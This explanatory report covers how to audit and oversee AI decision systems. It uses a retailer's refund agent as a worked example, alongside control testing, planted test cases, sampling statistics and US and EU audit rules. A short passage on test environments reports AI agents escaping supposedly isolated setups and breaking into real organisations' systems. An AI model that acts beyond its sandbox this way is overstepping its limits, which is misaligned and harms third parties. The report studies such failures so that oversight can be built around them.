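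The auditor also has to check that the controls operated on the right system. In the working draft *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose attaching any assurance to one particular deployment. They define a deployment by its model and version, its settings, the tools and login credentials it can use, where it runs, who is accountable for it and when that configuration was in force. At the retailer, the auditor would compare this description with the version and settings recorded for each sampled claim. Under the draft's scheme, a claim about an agent's controls fails if a named control appears in the documents but not in the running configuration, even if the agent's average performance is good.

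A retailer that buys its refund system cannot rely entirely on the vendor's audit. The vendor's report may be based on the assumption that each customer switches on certain controls, and the PCAOB tells auditors to check whether the customer has done so. Hsu and colleagues make a similar distinction between what a product can do and what one company has configured it to do.

The auditor doesn't have to fail a system over every lapse. The PCAOB accepts that an effective control may occasionally deviate from its design. Another control may make up for a weakness. If the retailer's bank refused any refund above $5,000, the worst losses from the missing filter would be much smaller, though a $4,000 refund for a $400 laptop would still get through. The auditor would have to test the bank's limit too.

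### How many tests a control needs

Suppose the auditor wants to be confident that the filter skips fewer than 5% of claims. She picks claims at random from the whole period and checks that the filter produced a result for each. If the filter really skipped 5%, the chance of finding no skipped claims among 59 picked at random would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. With 58 claims it would be 5.1%, so she needs to test at least 59 and find none skipped to say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. The PCAOB's own example uses 60 items with no failures. The PCAOB also says that two or more failures among the 60 may leave too high a risk that the true rate is above 5%. An auditor who plans to tolerate one failure needs 93 tests to reach the same confidence.

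A 5% failure rate may be far too high. If the control is a person's review of the 500 claims escalated each day, 5% would leave 25 claims a day unreviewed. Lowering the limit to 1% requires 299 tests without a failure. The PCAOB leaves the limit to the auditor's judgment but suggests 5% or less when she wants to rely heavily on the control and has no other tests of it.

The auditor has to spread the tests across the period. If she did all 59 in one afternoon, she would learn only that the filter worked then. Even 59 tests spread at random over six months would miss a two-day outage about half the time. A record of every change to the filter's settings would reveal such outages, if the engineers could not edit it.

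The PCAOB allows auditors to use the same sample to test a control and to look for errors, as long as the sample is large enough for both purposes and they evaluate the two results separately. The retailer's auditors already read 200 claims a day, and checking whether the filter had run would take them a few seconds per claim.

### Unchanged software and changing models

An automated control that has not changed may need very few tests. The filter's rule, "block any refund above the purchase price", works the same way on every claim. The PCAOB therefore lets auditors use *benchmarking*, in which they test a fully automated control once to establish a baseline. In later years, if they can verify that the control is unchanged, they may conclude without repeating the tests that it still works.

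This shortcut depends on other controls, so the auditor must keep testing the company's safeguards over who can change its programs, who has access to them and how they run. She also has to consider the data the control uses, since a correct rule applied to a wrong price list will allow the wrong refunds. The PCAOB gives the example of a control that assumes a file contains only positive amounts and stops working once negative ones appear. Auditors need to establish a new baseline from time to time for reasons like these.

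Benchmarking works much better for a fixed rule than for an AI model acting as an automated approver. A price limit applies to every refund in the same way, so a few tests on either side of the limit indicate how the rule will treat the rest. A language model may block one suspicious claim and allow another that differs only in wording, so an auditor would need many varied cases to estimate its catch rate, even if nobody changed the model.

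However, vendors change their models, and the retailer's staff may change the instructions they give a model. After an update, last year's tests apply only to the old version. The PCAOB considers a control better suited to benchmarking if the software rarely changes and the company has a reliable record of when it did. A retailer that uses a model over the internet may have neither stable software nor a reliable record of its changes.

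Hsu and colleagues would handle this by stating in advance which changes cancel an assurance, which require some retesting and which have no effect. A new model might cancel the retailer's assurance, while a new logo on the claims page would not. The retailer could also keep a fixed set of difficult claims and run it after every update. This would take little effort, but engineers who used the set too often might end up adjusting the model to those claims, so the auditor should withhold some claims from them.

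### Planted cases

A filter that should block something only once every two months gives auditors almost nothing to observe, but they can plant test cases. Each morning, the auditor could submit a false claim that leads to a proposed refund above the purchase price, payable to an account the retailer controls. If the filter blocked the payment, it was working that morning. If the payment went through, the retailer would lose nothing and would learn within a day of an outage that otherwise lasted six weeks.

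Planted cases test every step in the process, including those no one thought to inspect. The filter might be on and receive every claim but send the ones it blocks to an inbox nobody reads. Checking its settings would reveal nothing wrong, but a planted case would expose the problem because no one would respond to it.

Planted cases keep approvers alert and also give the auditor evidence of how well people carry out a control. If she plants 59 bad claims among the escalated cases and staff catch 41, their catch rate for claims of that kind is probably between 57% and 80%. A log showing only that staff signed off all 59 would make the review look perfect despite the 18 misses.

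The auditor, not the refund team, should choose the planted cases and their timing. She also has to remove them from the retailer's statistics afterwards. Planted cases can only test for failures she has imagined, so they should supplement a random sample of real decisions, not replace it.

### Escalated cases, corrections and scope

The auditor needs to establish that an escalated case reached someone with the time to consider it and the authority to refuse, not just that a person closed it. At the retailer, she could check how long each reviewer had the claim open, whether the reviewer looked at the courier's file, and whether the payment was still on hold during the review. She could also ask reviewers what happens to colleagues who reject too many claims, and compare their answers with performance reviews.

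In *Someone still has to sign it*, software developer James Randall argues that an audit can easily miss that reviewers have stopped reading the changes they approve. He explains that auditors working to common security standards sample change requests, test results and evidence of approval, and check that whoever wrote a change could not also put it into use. All of this evidence remains when reviewers stop reading, so the audit still passes but no longer provides assurance.

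Hsu and colleagues would consider the claim that people control an agent disproved if approval logs showed that reviewers accept its decisions reflexively. A high approval rate alone cannot show that approval is reflexive. Very short review times are better evidence, and results from planted test cases are better still.

In the discussion under *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, Royce Priem comments that nobody can reconstruct later what a reviewer saw or whether she could still intervene, unless the system recorded it at the time. So the retailer would have to save the contents of the approval screen and the payment status with each decision. Another commenter expects AI systems to collect such evidence automatically. A third replies that such systems could confirm that a review took place, but could not supply the reviewer's reasons if nobody had recorded them.

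The auditor should next follow a sample of known problems to see whether they led to corrections. For each wrong refund, she would check whether the retailer corrected it for the customer, found the cause, searched for similar cases and tested the fix. Once someone discovers that the filter was off, the retailer can apply the filter's rule to all 420,000 stored decisions in a few minutes. If staff only switched the filter back on, they would not know whether any oversized refunds had gone out.

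The cause of a failure also matters, and the PCAOB tells auditors to consider whether it was carelessness, a misunderstanding or something deliberate. An engineer who forgot a setting needs a reminder or an automatic alarm. If a manager had ordered him to leave the filter off because it slowed payments, the auditor would have reason to doubt the retailer's other controls.

Finally, she checks whether the system stayed within its scope. Software can do much of this for every decision, such as by searching the log for automatic payments above $300. She also needs to know what the system could have done. Suppose its login credentials would let it change customers' bank details, although it never has. Hsu and colleagues would then fail a claim about the agent's permitted actions, because the limit is written down but not enforced.

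In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on AI agents that help run computer networks and cloud services. They found comparatively strong evidence for agents that only read data and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for agents with permission to change settings or act on their own. They propose specifying, for each level of autonomy, which tools the agent may use, which independent checks it must pass, how to reverse its actions and what an audit must cover.

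### Test environments that were not isolated

Two cases in 2026 showed the risk of assuming that a control works. AI companies test their models' hacking skills in environments that are supposed to have no connection to outside systems. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in a separate case.

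Isolation is a control that can fail while test results still look normal. Someone therefore has to attempt a harmless outside connection from within the environment, confirm that it fails, and repeat the check whenever the configuration changes. Someone should also monitor from outside the environment for unexpected traffic, since a check run inside it could share its faults. An organisation with only a diagram of the environment and an engineer's assurance would have evidence of how the isolation was designed and what the engineer said about it, but not evidence that it works.

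### Who must undergo an audit

The best-known audit duties for technology companies apply only to very large ones, and none would cover the retailer.

| Source of the duty | Who must undergo an audit | What the auditor examines | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission order | Meta | Its privacy programme | Every two years |
| EU Digital Services Act | Designated platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Compliance with the Act, including duties to assess and reduce risks | Every year |
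| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of the largest AI models with annual revenue above $500 million | Compliance with the developer's own safety framework | Every year from 2028 |

The Federal Trade Commission's order requires Meta's assessor to rely on independent fact-gathering, sampling and testing, and not mainly on what Meta's managers assert. This requirement closely resembles the PCAOB's rule about inquiry. Under the order, the assessor could examine whether the automated risk reviews described earlier worked as Meta says, at least where they concern privacy.

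Under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, platforms pay for their own audits, but the auditor must be independent and have access to the relevant data and premises. If the auditor's opinion is not positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will respond to the recommendations or why it will not follow them. Platforms must also publish the audit reports, but may remove confidential information.

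Illinois passed its law in July 2026. Developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and outside auditors will check whether they comply with it, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general will receive the full report, and the public will see a redacted summary. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

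Sources disagree about whether New York requires a comparable audit. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York requires a single audit when a developer becomes large enough for its law to apply. The law firm Latham & Watkins finds no equivalent to the Illinois audit in New York or California.

TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that Illinois would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Didech addressed whether auditors could be found, but TechNet was also asking what they would measure against.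 Under the law, they measure a developer against its own framework. That gives them something definite to test, but a company that promises little will find it easier to pass.

California legislators introduced AB 1405 in 2025 to create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them. A register can help companies find an auditor and help the public identify a bad one, but it cannot show whether a particular audit tested the controls.

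In September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House accord on advanced AI. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These arrangements resemble those at a listed company. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that received a bad audit could leave without breaking the law.

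### Proposals for auditing AI developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more detailed plan, in which independent experts would use non-public information to verify safety and security claims made by developers of the most capable AI models. The auditors would examine the whole company, including its computer security, its decision-making and the models that only its own staff use, because testing a released model alone could miss a danger elsewhere in the company.

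Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company provides. At the next, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors have more access to non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

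These levels would help readers interpret a clean report. "The auditor found no problems" could mean that she read the company's documents or that she tested its systems herself. Hsu and colleagues distinguish similar levels for individual agents. A company can merely assert that an agent is reliable, test it in its own environment, or have a qualified outsider run the same tests.

Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks as systems change. They propose that auditors examine slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, hold extra reviews after a new release or serious incident, and use software to monitor settings continuously. Auditors would list the conditions each finding depends on, and the finding would lapse when those conditions no longer hold. For the retailer, "the filter is on" would be one such condition,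 and the monitoring software would cancel the finding on the day of the update.

### Independence, access and box-ticking

Companies usually choose and pay their auditors, so an auditor may hesitate to fail a company for fear of losing it as a client. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. They also want researchers to explore other ways of paying auditors, and they want a body like the PCAOB to supervise auditors. The Digital Services Act already bars fees that depend on the audit's result and limits how long one auditor can serve the same platform.

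A company might reply that its own staff understand the system far better than an outsider could. The PCAOB's standard offers a compromise by letting outside auditors use the work of internal auditors who are competent and objective. The outside auditors should do more of the testing themselves as the risk increases, and should not use the work of anyone with little objectivity, however competent. At the retailer, internal auditors could check routine claims, while an outsider tested the filter and planted the cases.

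An auditor's independence is of little use if she cannot see the records she needs. The PCAOB requires an auditor whose client restricts the scope of her work either to withdraw or to state that she cannot give an opinion. Under these rules, if the retailer refused to release the history of its settings, an outside auditor could not just report that she had found no fault in what she saw. Nor could she list the tests she did complete, because readers could mistake them for reassurance.

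AI developers have legitimate reasons to restrict access, since a leak could expose trade secrets or help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read sensitive material on the company's premises under strict confidentiality. They also suggest using AI to summarise information that is too sensitive to share. The auditor would then have to test the summaries, particularly if the company's own model wrote them. Otherwise she would again be relying on inquiry.

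Some critics fear that audits become box-ticking, and there is precedent for this. Under a Federal Trade Commission order, PwC assessed Facebook's privacy controls for the two years to February 2017 and found them effective. During that period, Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained its users' data. Brundage and colleagues list box-ticking among the main challenges for their own proposal. They would let auditors choose their own measures and change the scope when they find something unexpected, instead of confirming that the company followed a method the company had chosen.

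Unpredictable tests and planted cases also make box-ticking harder, because a company cannot prepare the paperwork for a test it doesn't know about. But an auditor can verify every control and still miss bad decisions, such as those caused by company rules that are too lax. The PCAOB therefore requires financial auditors to examine the significant figures in the accounts even when the controls appear good. The retailer's auditors would likewise have to keep reading refund claims after confirming that the filter was on.

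## When a good record justifies a wider scope

Suppose the retailer's filter has worked for eight weeks and its auditors have found few wrong refunds. The head of refunds now wants to raise the limit for automatic payments from $300 to $1,000, citing the system's record. But that record covers a limited number of decisions, nearly all of them about small refunds, and its reliability depends on how well the auditors checked them.

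### What Utah's gates can establish

Utah's prescription pilots can stop requiring physician approval after a few hundred cases. Even if 300 cases pass without harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 1% (by the rule of three, at 95% confidence), which could mean a lot of harm across many prescriptions.

| Cases without a serious event | Where the number comes from | Highest plausible rate | Events in 100,000 cases at that rate |
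|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Nolla's first stage | 3% | 3,000 |
| 500 | Nolla's second stage | 0.6% | 600 |
| 1,250 | Legion's first two stages, or Doctronic's as first agreed | 0.24% | 240 |

These are the highest rates that are plausible given a clean record, and the true rates may be far lower. They also depend on what counts as an event. While physicians approve each renewal, a dangerous one should never reach the patient, so the state has to count dangerous proposals as well as injuries. Once physicians stop approving each renewal, the state also has to find out about the injuries. Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires the company to report harm "of which Participant becomes aware", so a patient who falls ill and goes to another doctor may never appear in its reports.

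Agreement rates are uncertain too. If physicians agree with Nolla's system in 95 of 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 89% to 98%. A system with a true rate of 93% would meet the requirement of 95 agreements in 100 cases about 29% of the time, and one with a true rate of 96% would miss it about 21% of the time. If a company could try again after failing, the 93% system would have about an even chance of passing within two attempts. A gate therefore needs a rule about retakes, such as requiring the company to find and fix a cause before it collects a new sample.

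Legion's gates are stricter. It can have at most four disagreements in its first 250 requests, and exactly four would give an interval of about 96% to 99.6% for the agreement rate. It can have at most nine in the next 1,000, and exactly nine would give about 98.3% to 99.6%. The second result is much stronger evidence, but it comes only after physicians have stopped approving requests in advance.

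### Records that weak approval produces

So far we have assumed that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only 13.6%, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, the retailer's true error rate of 1% will appear in its records as 0.136%. At that catch rate, 1,250 cases without a recorded error are compatible with a true rate of up to 1.8%, compared with 0.24% if reviewers caught every error.

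A bad system could pass a demanding gate this way. Suppose a system is wrong on 10% of requests and its reviewers catch 13.6% of the errors. The reviewers will disagree with it about 1.4% of the time, and it will pass Legion's first gate about three times in four. Utah's physicians probably catch a much larger share of errors, since they did not agree with 9% of the renewals Doctronic's system recommended. But their catch rate is unknown, and the gate gives companies an incentive to review less carefully, because that produces a better record.

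False alarms make the record harder to interpret. If the system gets 1% of decisions wrong, and reviewers catch 13.6% of those errors but also reject 1% of correct decisions, they will disagree with 1.13% of all decisions. Caught errors account for 0.14% and wrongly rejected decisions for 0.99%. The disagreement rate is close to the system's error rate only by coincidence, because most disagreements are reviewers' mistakes. If the system's error rate rose to 5%, the disagreement rate would rise only to 1.63%.

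The retailer can correct the record with the same blind rechecks it could use on its auditors. If approvers stop 14 of the day's 100 errors, the other 86 are among roughly 9,990 approved claims, and a sample of 1,000 of those claims would contain about nine errors. The confidence interval for nine in 1,000 starts at 0.4%, so the sample would show that the recorded 0.136% is too low. At five minutes a claim, the check takes 83 hours, half the time the approvers spend in a day.

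The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* calls on companies to publish each quarter how often reviewers disagree with the AI, alongside a measured rate of disagreement between people. They should also publish the date of each move to a new phase and the results that triggered it. Suppose two physicians who judge separately agree on 93% of renewals, but a physician who has seen the AI's answer agrees with it on 99%. The AI might be unusually good at choosing answers that physicians accept, but the physician is more likely to be deferring to it. The comparison works only if the first two physicians judge separately.

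### Dodge's plan

In 1943, Harold Dodge, a quality engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a rule for factories that reduces inspection after good results and restores it after bad ones. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes the steps. An inspector checks every item until i in a row are free of defects. She then checks only a fraction f of the items until she finds a defect, when she returns to checking every item.

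The retailer could apply the rule to refunds by holding the selected claims for a person and paying the rest at once. Suppose a share p of claims is wrong and reviewers catch every error they see. The average length of each phase, in claims, is:

- Full checking: (1 − (1 − p)ⁱ) ÷ (p × (1 − p)ⁱ)
- Sampling: 1 ÷ (f × p)

People check every claim in the first phase and a fraction f in the second. Dividing the claims they check by all the claims in both phases gives the average share inspected:

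f ÷ (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)ⁱ)

With i = 100, f = 0.1 and p = 1%, full checking lasts about 173 claims on average and sampling lasts about 1,000. Reviewers therefore check about 23% of claims and stop 23 of the day's 100 errors. If they catch only 13.6% of the errors in the claims they check, we replace p with 0.136 × p, because only the errors they notice affect the plan. The share of claims checked then falls to about 11%, and reviewers stop one or two errors a day.

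| True error rate | Share inspected, perfect reviewers | Wrong decisions that take effect, per 10,000 | Share inspected, 13.6% catch rate | Wrong decisions that take effect, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11% | 9 | 10% | 10 |
| 1% | 23% | 77 | 11% | 98 |
| 2% | 46% | 109 | 13% | 197 |
| 5% | 95% | 25 | 18% | 488 |

With perfect reviewers, the plan limits the damage however bad the system is. As the error rate rises, people check more claims, so the number of wrong decisions that take effect peaks at about 109 in 10,000. Engineers call this peak the *average outgoing quality limit*. *GERT Analysis of Dodge's CSP-1 Continuous Sampling Plan* (Shankar and Mohapatra, 1994) gives a procedure for choosing i and f to meet a chosen limit with the least inspection. With weak reviewers this protection almost disappears, because the plan counts the errors they miss as correct decisions.

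The formula also assumes that every item has the same chance of being defective, regardless of the others. *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, by Derman, Johns and Lieberman, works out the limits for modified versions of the plan without that assumption. The assumption is unlikely to hold for an AI system, whose errors may arrive in a burst after an update. Suppose the error rate jumps to 5% while the retailer is checking one claim in ten. Reviewers who caught every error in the sample would find the first wrong decision after about 200 claims, or half an hour. By then, about nine other wrong decisions would have taken effect. If the retailer checked its sample the next morning instead, about 500 wrong decisions could take effect first.

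The 23% average also does not show how much staffing needs vary. Full checking at a minute per claim requires about seven people working at any time, while sampling requires fewer than one. The retailer must either keep the extra staff available or let claims wait whenever the plan calls for full checking.

### Failures too rare to test for

Checking a few thousand claims is enough to estimate an error rate near 1%, but not to show that a disaster will almost never happen. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered software that has run for a time t₀ without failing. If failures occur at a constant unknown rate, and the observer starts with no view about that rate, the chance of surviving a further time t is:

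t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After eight clean weeks, the retailer therefore has only an even chance of eight more. It can be 90% confident of about six more clean days. Regulators want catastrophic failures in airliners to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. An airliner's software would need to run for a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years on one aircraft, to have even odds of running for another billion without one.

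Driverless cars face a similar obstacle. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a calculation by Kalra and Paddock that a car would need 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no more deadly than the average American driver. American drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles, so the rule of three gives a similar answer, about 300 million miles. Strong evidence from elsewhere reduces the distance, but someone already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than the target would still need 69 million miles.

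Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because the most common faults tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini analysed a command and control system whose total running time in testing grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

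The retailer therefore cannot use a clean record to show that its system will never propose a $40,000 refund for a $400 laptop. It is better off relying on its filter and the bank's limit, which are far easier to test than the system's judgment.

### Building confidence step by step

Bishop and colleagues accept these limits but argue that organisations can ask for less proof. Before allowing ten cars on the road for a month, a regulator needs enough confidence that they will be safe for that month, not proof that they will be safe for their whole lives. A safe month can then justify a larger trial.

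In their method, engineers first use the system's design and earlier tests to estimate the probability that it has no dangerous fault. They then assume that any fault would be the worst kind, one that shows up rarely enough to have had a good chance of staying hidden so far. From this they calculate how much future operation a clean record supports.

Suppose the retailer has just had eight weeks without an oversized refund and wants to be 95% confident that none will occur over some further period. If it was 82% confident before those eight weeks that its software had no such fault, that period can be eight weeks. If it was 92% confident, the period can be 40 weeks, and if it was 50% confident, only 11 days. In each case, the retailer can review the evidence again before the period ends.

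The calculation counts decisions, so if the retailer doubled the number of automatic refunds per week, the eight weeks would shrink to four. For a fleet of cars that grows at a steady rate from zero, Bishop and colleagues show that a record supporting k times as much future operation supports only √(k + 1) − 1 times as much calendar time. With k = 5, a clean year supports about another year and a half of operation rather than five years.

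In one example, engineers testing cars accept at most a 10% chance of an accident in the next step. They start out 80% confident that the cars will cause no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres. For roughly the first 100 car-months, that rate is low enough to treat the cars as having no fault. One car runs for a month, then three for a month, then nine for a month. After these 13 car-months without an accident, the nine cars can run for another 4.3 months.

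The result depends heavily on that initial estimate. A company eager to expand will be tempted to choose a high one, and eight clean weeks would do little to show that it was too high. The simplest version of the method also suits only failures that good design might rule out completely, so it cannot apply to ordinary wrong refunds, which the retailer knows its system makes. People affected by the early steps bear the risk, so they should be able to decline, as patients in the Doctronic pilot can by asking for a physician.

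### Unfamiliar cases

The head of refunds wants to use the system's record on claims up to $300 to justify automatic payments up to $1,000. The retailer's figures show why this is risky. The system's error rate was 0.6% on claims it decided alone and 8% on those it escalated. If the retailer stopped escalating claims because of the system's low error rate on the others, the system would start deciding claims that are about 13 times as likely to be wrong.

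A larger record of small claims doesn't help justify automating large ones. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing AI components in vehicles, estimates a separate probability of failure for each kind of situation instead of pooling them. For refunds, 3,000 clean cases support an upper limit of 0.1% on the overall error rate, but if only 60 of them were for more than $300, the limit for those larger claims is 5%. Utah's change to counting prescriptions by drug group also separates cases by type, though with 250 clean cases in each group, an error rate of 1.2% is still plausible.

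To extend its record to new cases, the retailer would have to argue that the new cases resemble the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software has no accepted measure of similarity. They also show that success with earlier products is weaker evidence than it seems. If a company has developed n products successfully and we start with no view about its methods, the expected chance of success for the next is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), which is only 83% after four successes.

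A trial in which the system's decisions have no effect is better evidence. For claims between $300 and $1,000, the system could record what it would have done while staff decide each case without seeing its answer. If the system made no mistakes in 299 such claims, the retailer could be 95% confident that the system's error rate on claims of this size is below 1%.

Once approval is removed, the system also has to recognize when to ask for help. Hsu and colleagues distinguish agents whose every important action a person approves from agents that work alone and ask for help when unsure. They see the risk with the second kind in the handover to a person. A system that never asked for help would cause little harm while careful people approved everything, so its record under approval may be weak evidence of whether it escalates the right cases. The retailer should therefore score the system's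 escalation decisions during the approval stage, before it relies on them.

### A changed model

Every result so far comes from a particular version of the system. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do, and that running the new version for a long time seems to be the only way to become confident in a fix. A change that improves the system overall can still make it worse in some cases. When Anthropic strengthened its automated approver after Apollo Research's tests, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

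Doctronic's agreement provides for regular updates to the system's guidelines and safety settings during the pilot, and for using patients' outcomes in training. But it doesn't specify which updates would restart the count of 250, so a company could collect most of its clean cases with one version of the system and leave the approval stage with another version.

Starting again after every small update would be wasteful, since the old record is still partly relevant to the new version. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) study how far a vehicle's record from before a change can support claims about it afterwards, in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains that such arguments assume the change was an improvement. That assumption may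 be reasonable when engineers correct one line of a refund rule, but it is much harder to justify when a vendor replaces the whole language model.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a partial answer for medical devices that contain AI. Manufacturers normally need a new review before making a significant change to a device. Since a change in the law in 2022, they can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the original application. The plan has three parts:

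- a description of the changes the manufacturer expects to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including the performance each new version must reach
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will control those risks

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application, as long as it follows the protocol. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new review.

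The retailer could write a similar plan for retraining its system each month on documents from new couriers. Before release, each version would have to decide 3,000 stored claims that the engineers had never seen, with no more than 30 errors and no proposed refund above the purchase price. If it failed, the retailer would keep using the old version. The plan would work less well for switching to another company's model, because nobody could describe in advance how that model would differ, so the retailer should return to an earlier stage if it switches.

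An update to a shared platform can affect many systems at once. Hsu and colleagues note that a fault in the platform would appear in every agent built on it, so they would cancel the assurance of all those agents if the platform's own assurance failed. Because the agents would share such a fault, clean records from ten of them are not ten independent pieces of evidence.

### People and systems that adapt

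Even if the system and the types of claim stay the same, people may adapt to the checks. A fraudster who learns that staff review claims above $300 will ask for $290. If the retailer raises the limit to $1,000, he will ask for $990, and the earlier record will not include his larger claims.

Reviewers may also pay less attention to a system that has been right for months, which makes its record look even better. Some software users remove the checks altogether. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code's users had switched off permission prompts or told the agent not to ask again about operating system commands. The share with standing permissions was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, according to Anthropic. Approval rates from January and June may therefore cover different sets of requests.

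If the retailer trained its AI system on the claims that staff approved, the system would learn to make decisions that staff approve, including the kinds of mistake they tend to miss. Staff would agree with the system more often, but its error rate would not fall. The retailer could reduce this problem by training the system on decisions that experts made without seeing the system's answer.

Unannounced samples, planted cases and facts that emerge later, such as a missing laptop turning up for sale, give the retailer evidence that is harder to game. If the agreement rate improves but these results don't, the improvement is probably not real.

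### Rules for narrowing scope

In Dodge's plan, an inspector needs 100 clean items to reduce checking but only one defect to restore it. That imbalance makes sense for automated decisions too. If the retailer returns to human approval unnecessarily, it pays for extra labour and customers wait, but keeping a faulty system running loses money that it can't fully recover.

Returning to full approval after every wrong refund would be excessive, though, because auditors expect to find two a day at an error rate of 1%. Under its existing rule, the retailer returns to full approval if auditors find seven or more errors in a day's sample of 200. At the normal error rate, this would happen by chance about once in eight months. If the rate rose to 3%, the retailer would take two or three days on average to return to full approval, but at 2% it would take about nine. To detect slower deterioration,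 the retailer can also return to full approval when auditors find 60 or more errors in 20 days. This gives it a 99% chance of detecting a 2% error rate over that period, with about a one in 500 chance of a false alarm at the normal rate.

Other triggers don't require an error, because the evidence that justified the wider scope can go out of date. Hsu and colleagues would give every assurance an expiry date. Utah's agreement with Doctronic also expires after 12 months, though the company can request one extension of up to another 12. If the company breaks its obligations during that period, the agreement provides for further reports, a plan to fix the problem and finally termination, but no automatic return to physician approval.

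For the retailer, a fuller set of rules might look like this.

| Trigger | Immediate response | Condition for widening again |
|---|---|---|
| One automatic payment above the limit | Staff approve every claim the fault could affect | Engineers fix the cause, search past claims and pass a planted test |
| Seven errors in a day's 200, or 60 in 20 days | Staff approve the affected type of claim, or all claims if the cause is unclear | The system passes the original gate again with new cases |
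| A new model, or a change outside the agreed plan | The system returns to the previous stage | The new version passes that stage's gate |
| A control was off, or the log is incomplete | Staff approve claims until it is restored | The clean period starts again from zero |
| Blind re-judging shows that reviewers miss most errors | The retailer stops relying on their agreement rate | Reviewers who decide without seeing the AI's answer produce a new record |
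| Six months without a renewed decision | The system returns to the previous stage | The head of audit reviews current evidence |

Returning to an earlier stage helps only if that stage provides a better check. Claude Code returns to manual approval after repeated blocks, but the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught far fewer dangerous commands than the automated approver did. Someone called in after repeated blocks may be more alert than those testers, but the experiment did not measure that. The retailer could add a person's approval while keeping its automated approver running, so that narrowing the scope doesn't remove a working control.

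The retailer also needs a rule for when to stop using the system. Under Dodge's plan, a system with a 1% error rate takes about 173 claims on average to get 100 right in a row. At 5%, it takes more than 3,000. If the system has not reached 100 in a row after 2,000 claims, the retailer should stop using it until engineers have found the cause, because by then staff are probably checking every decision of a system that gets one in twenty or thirty wrong.
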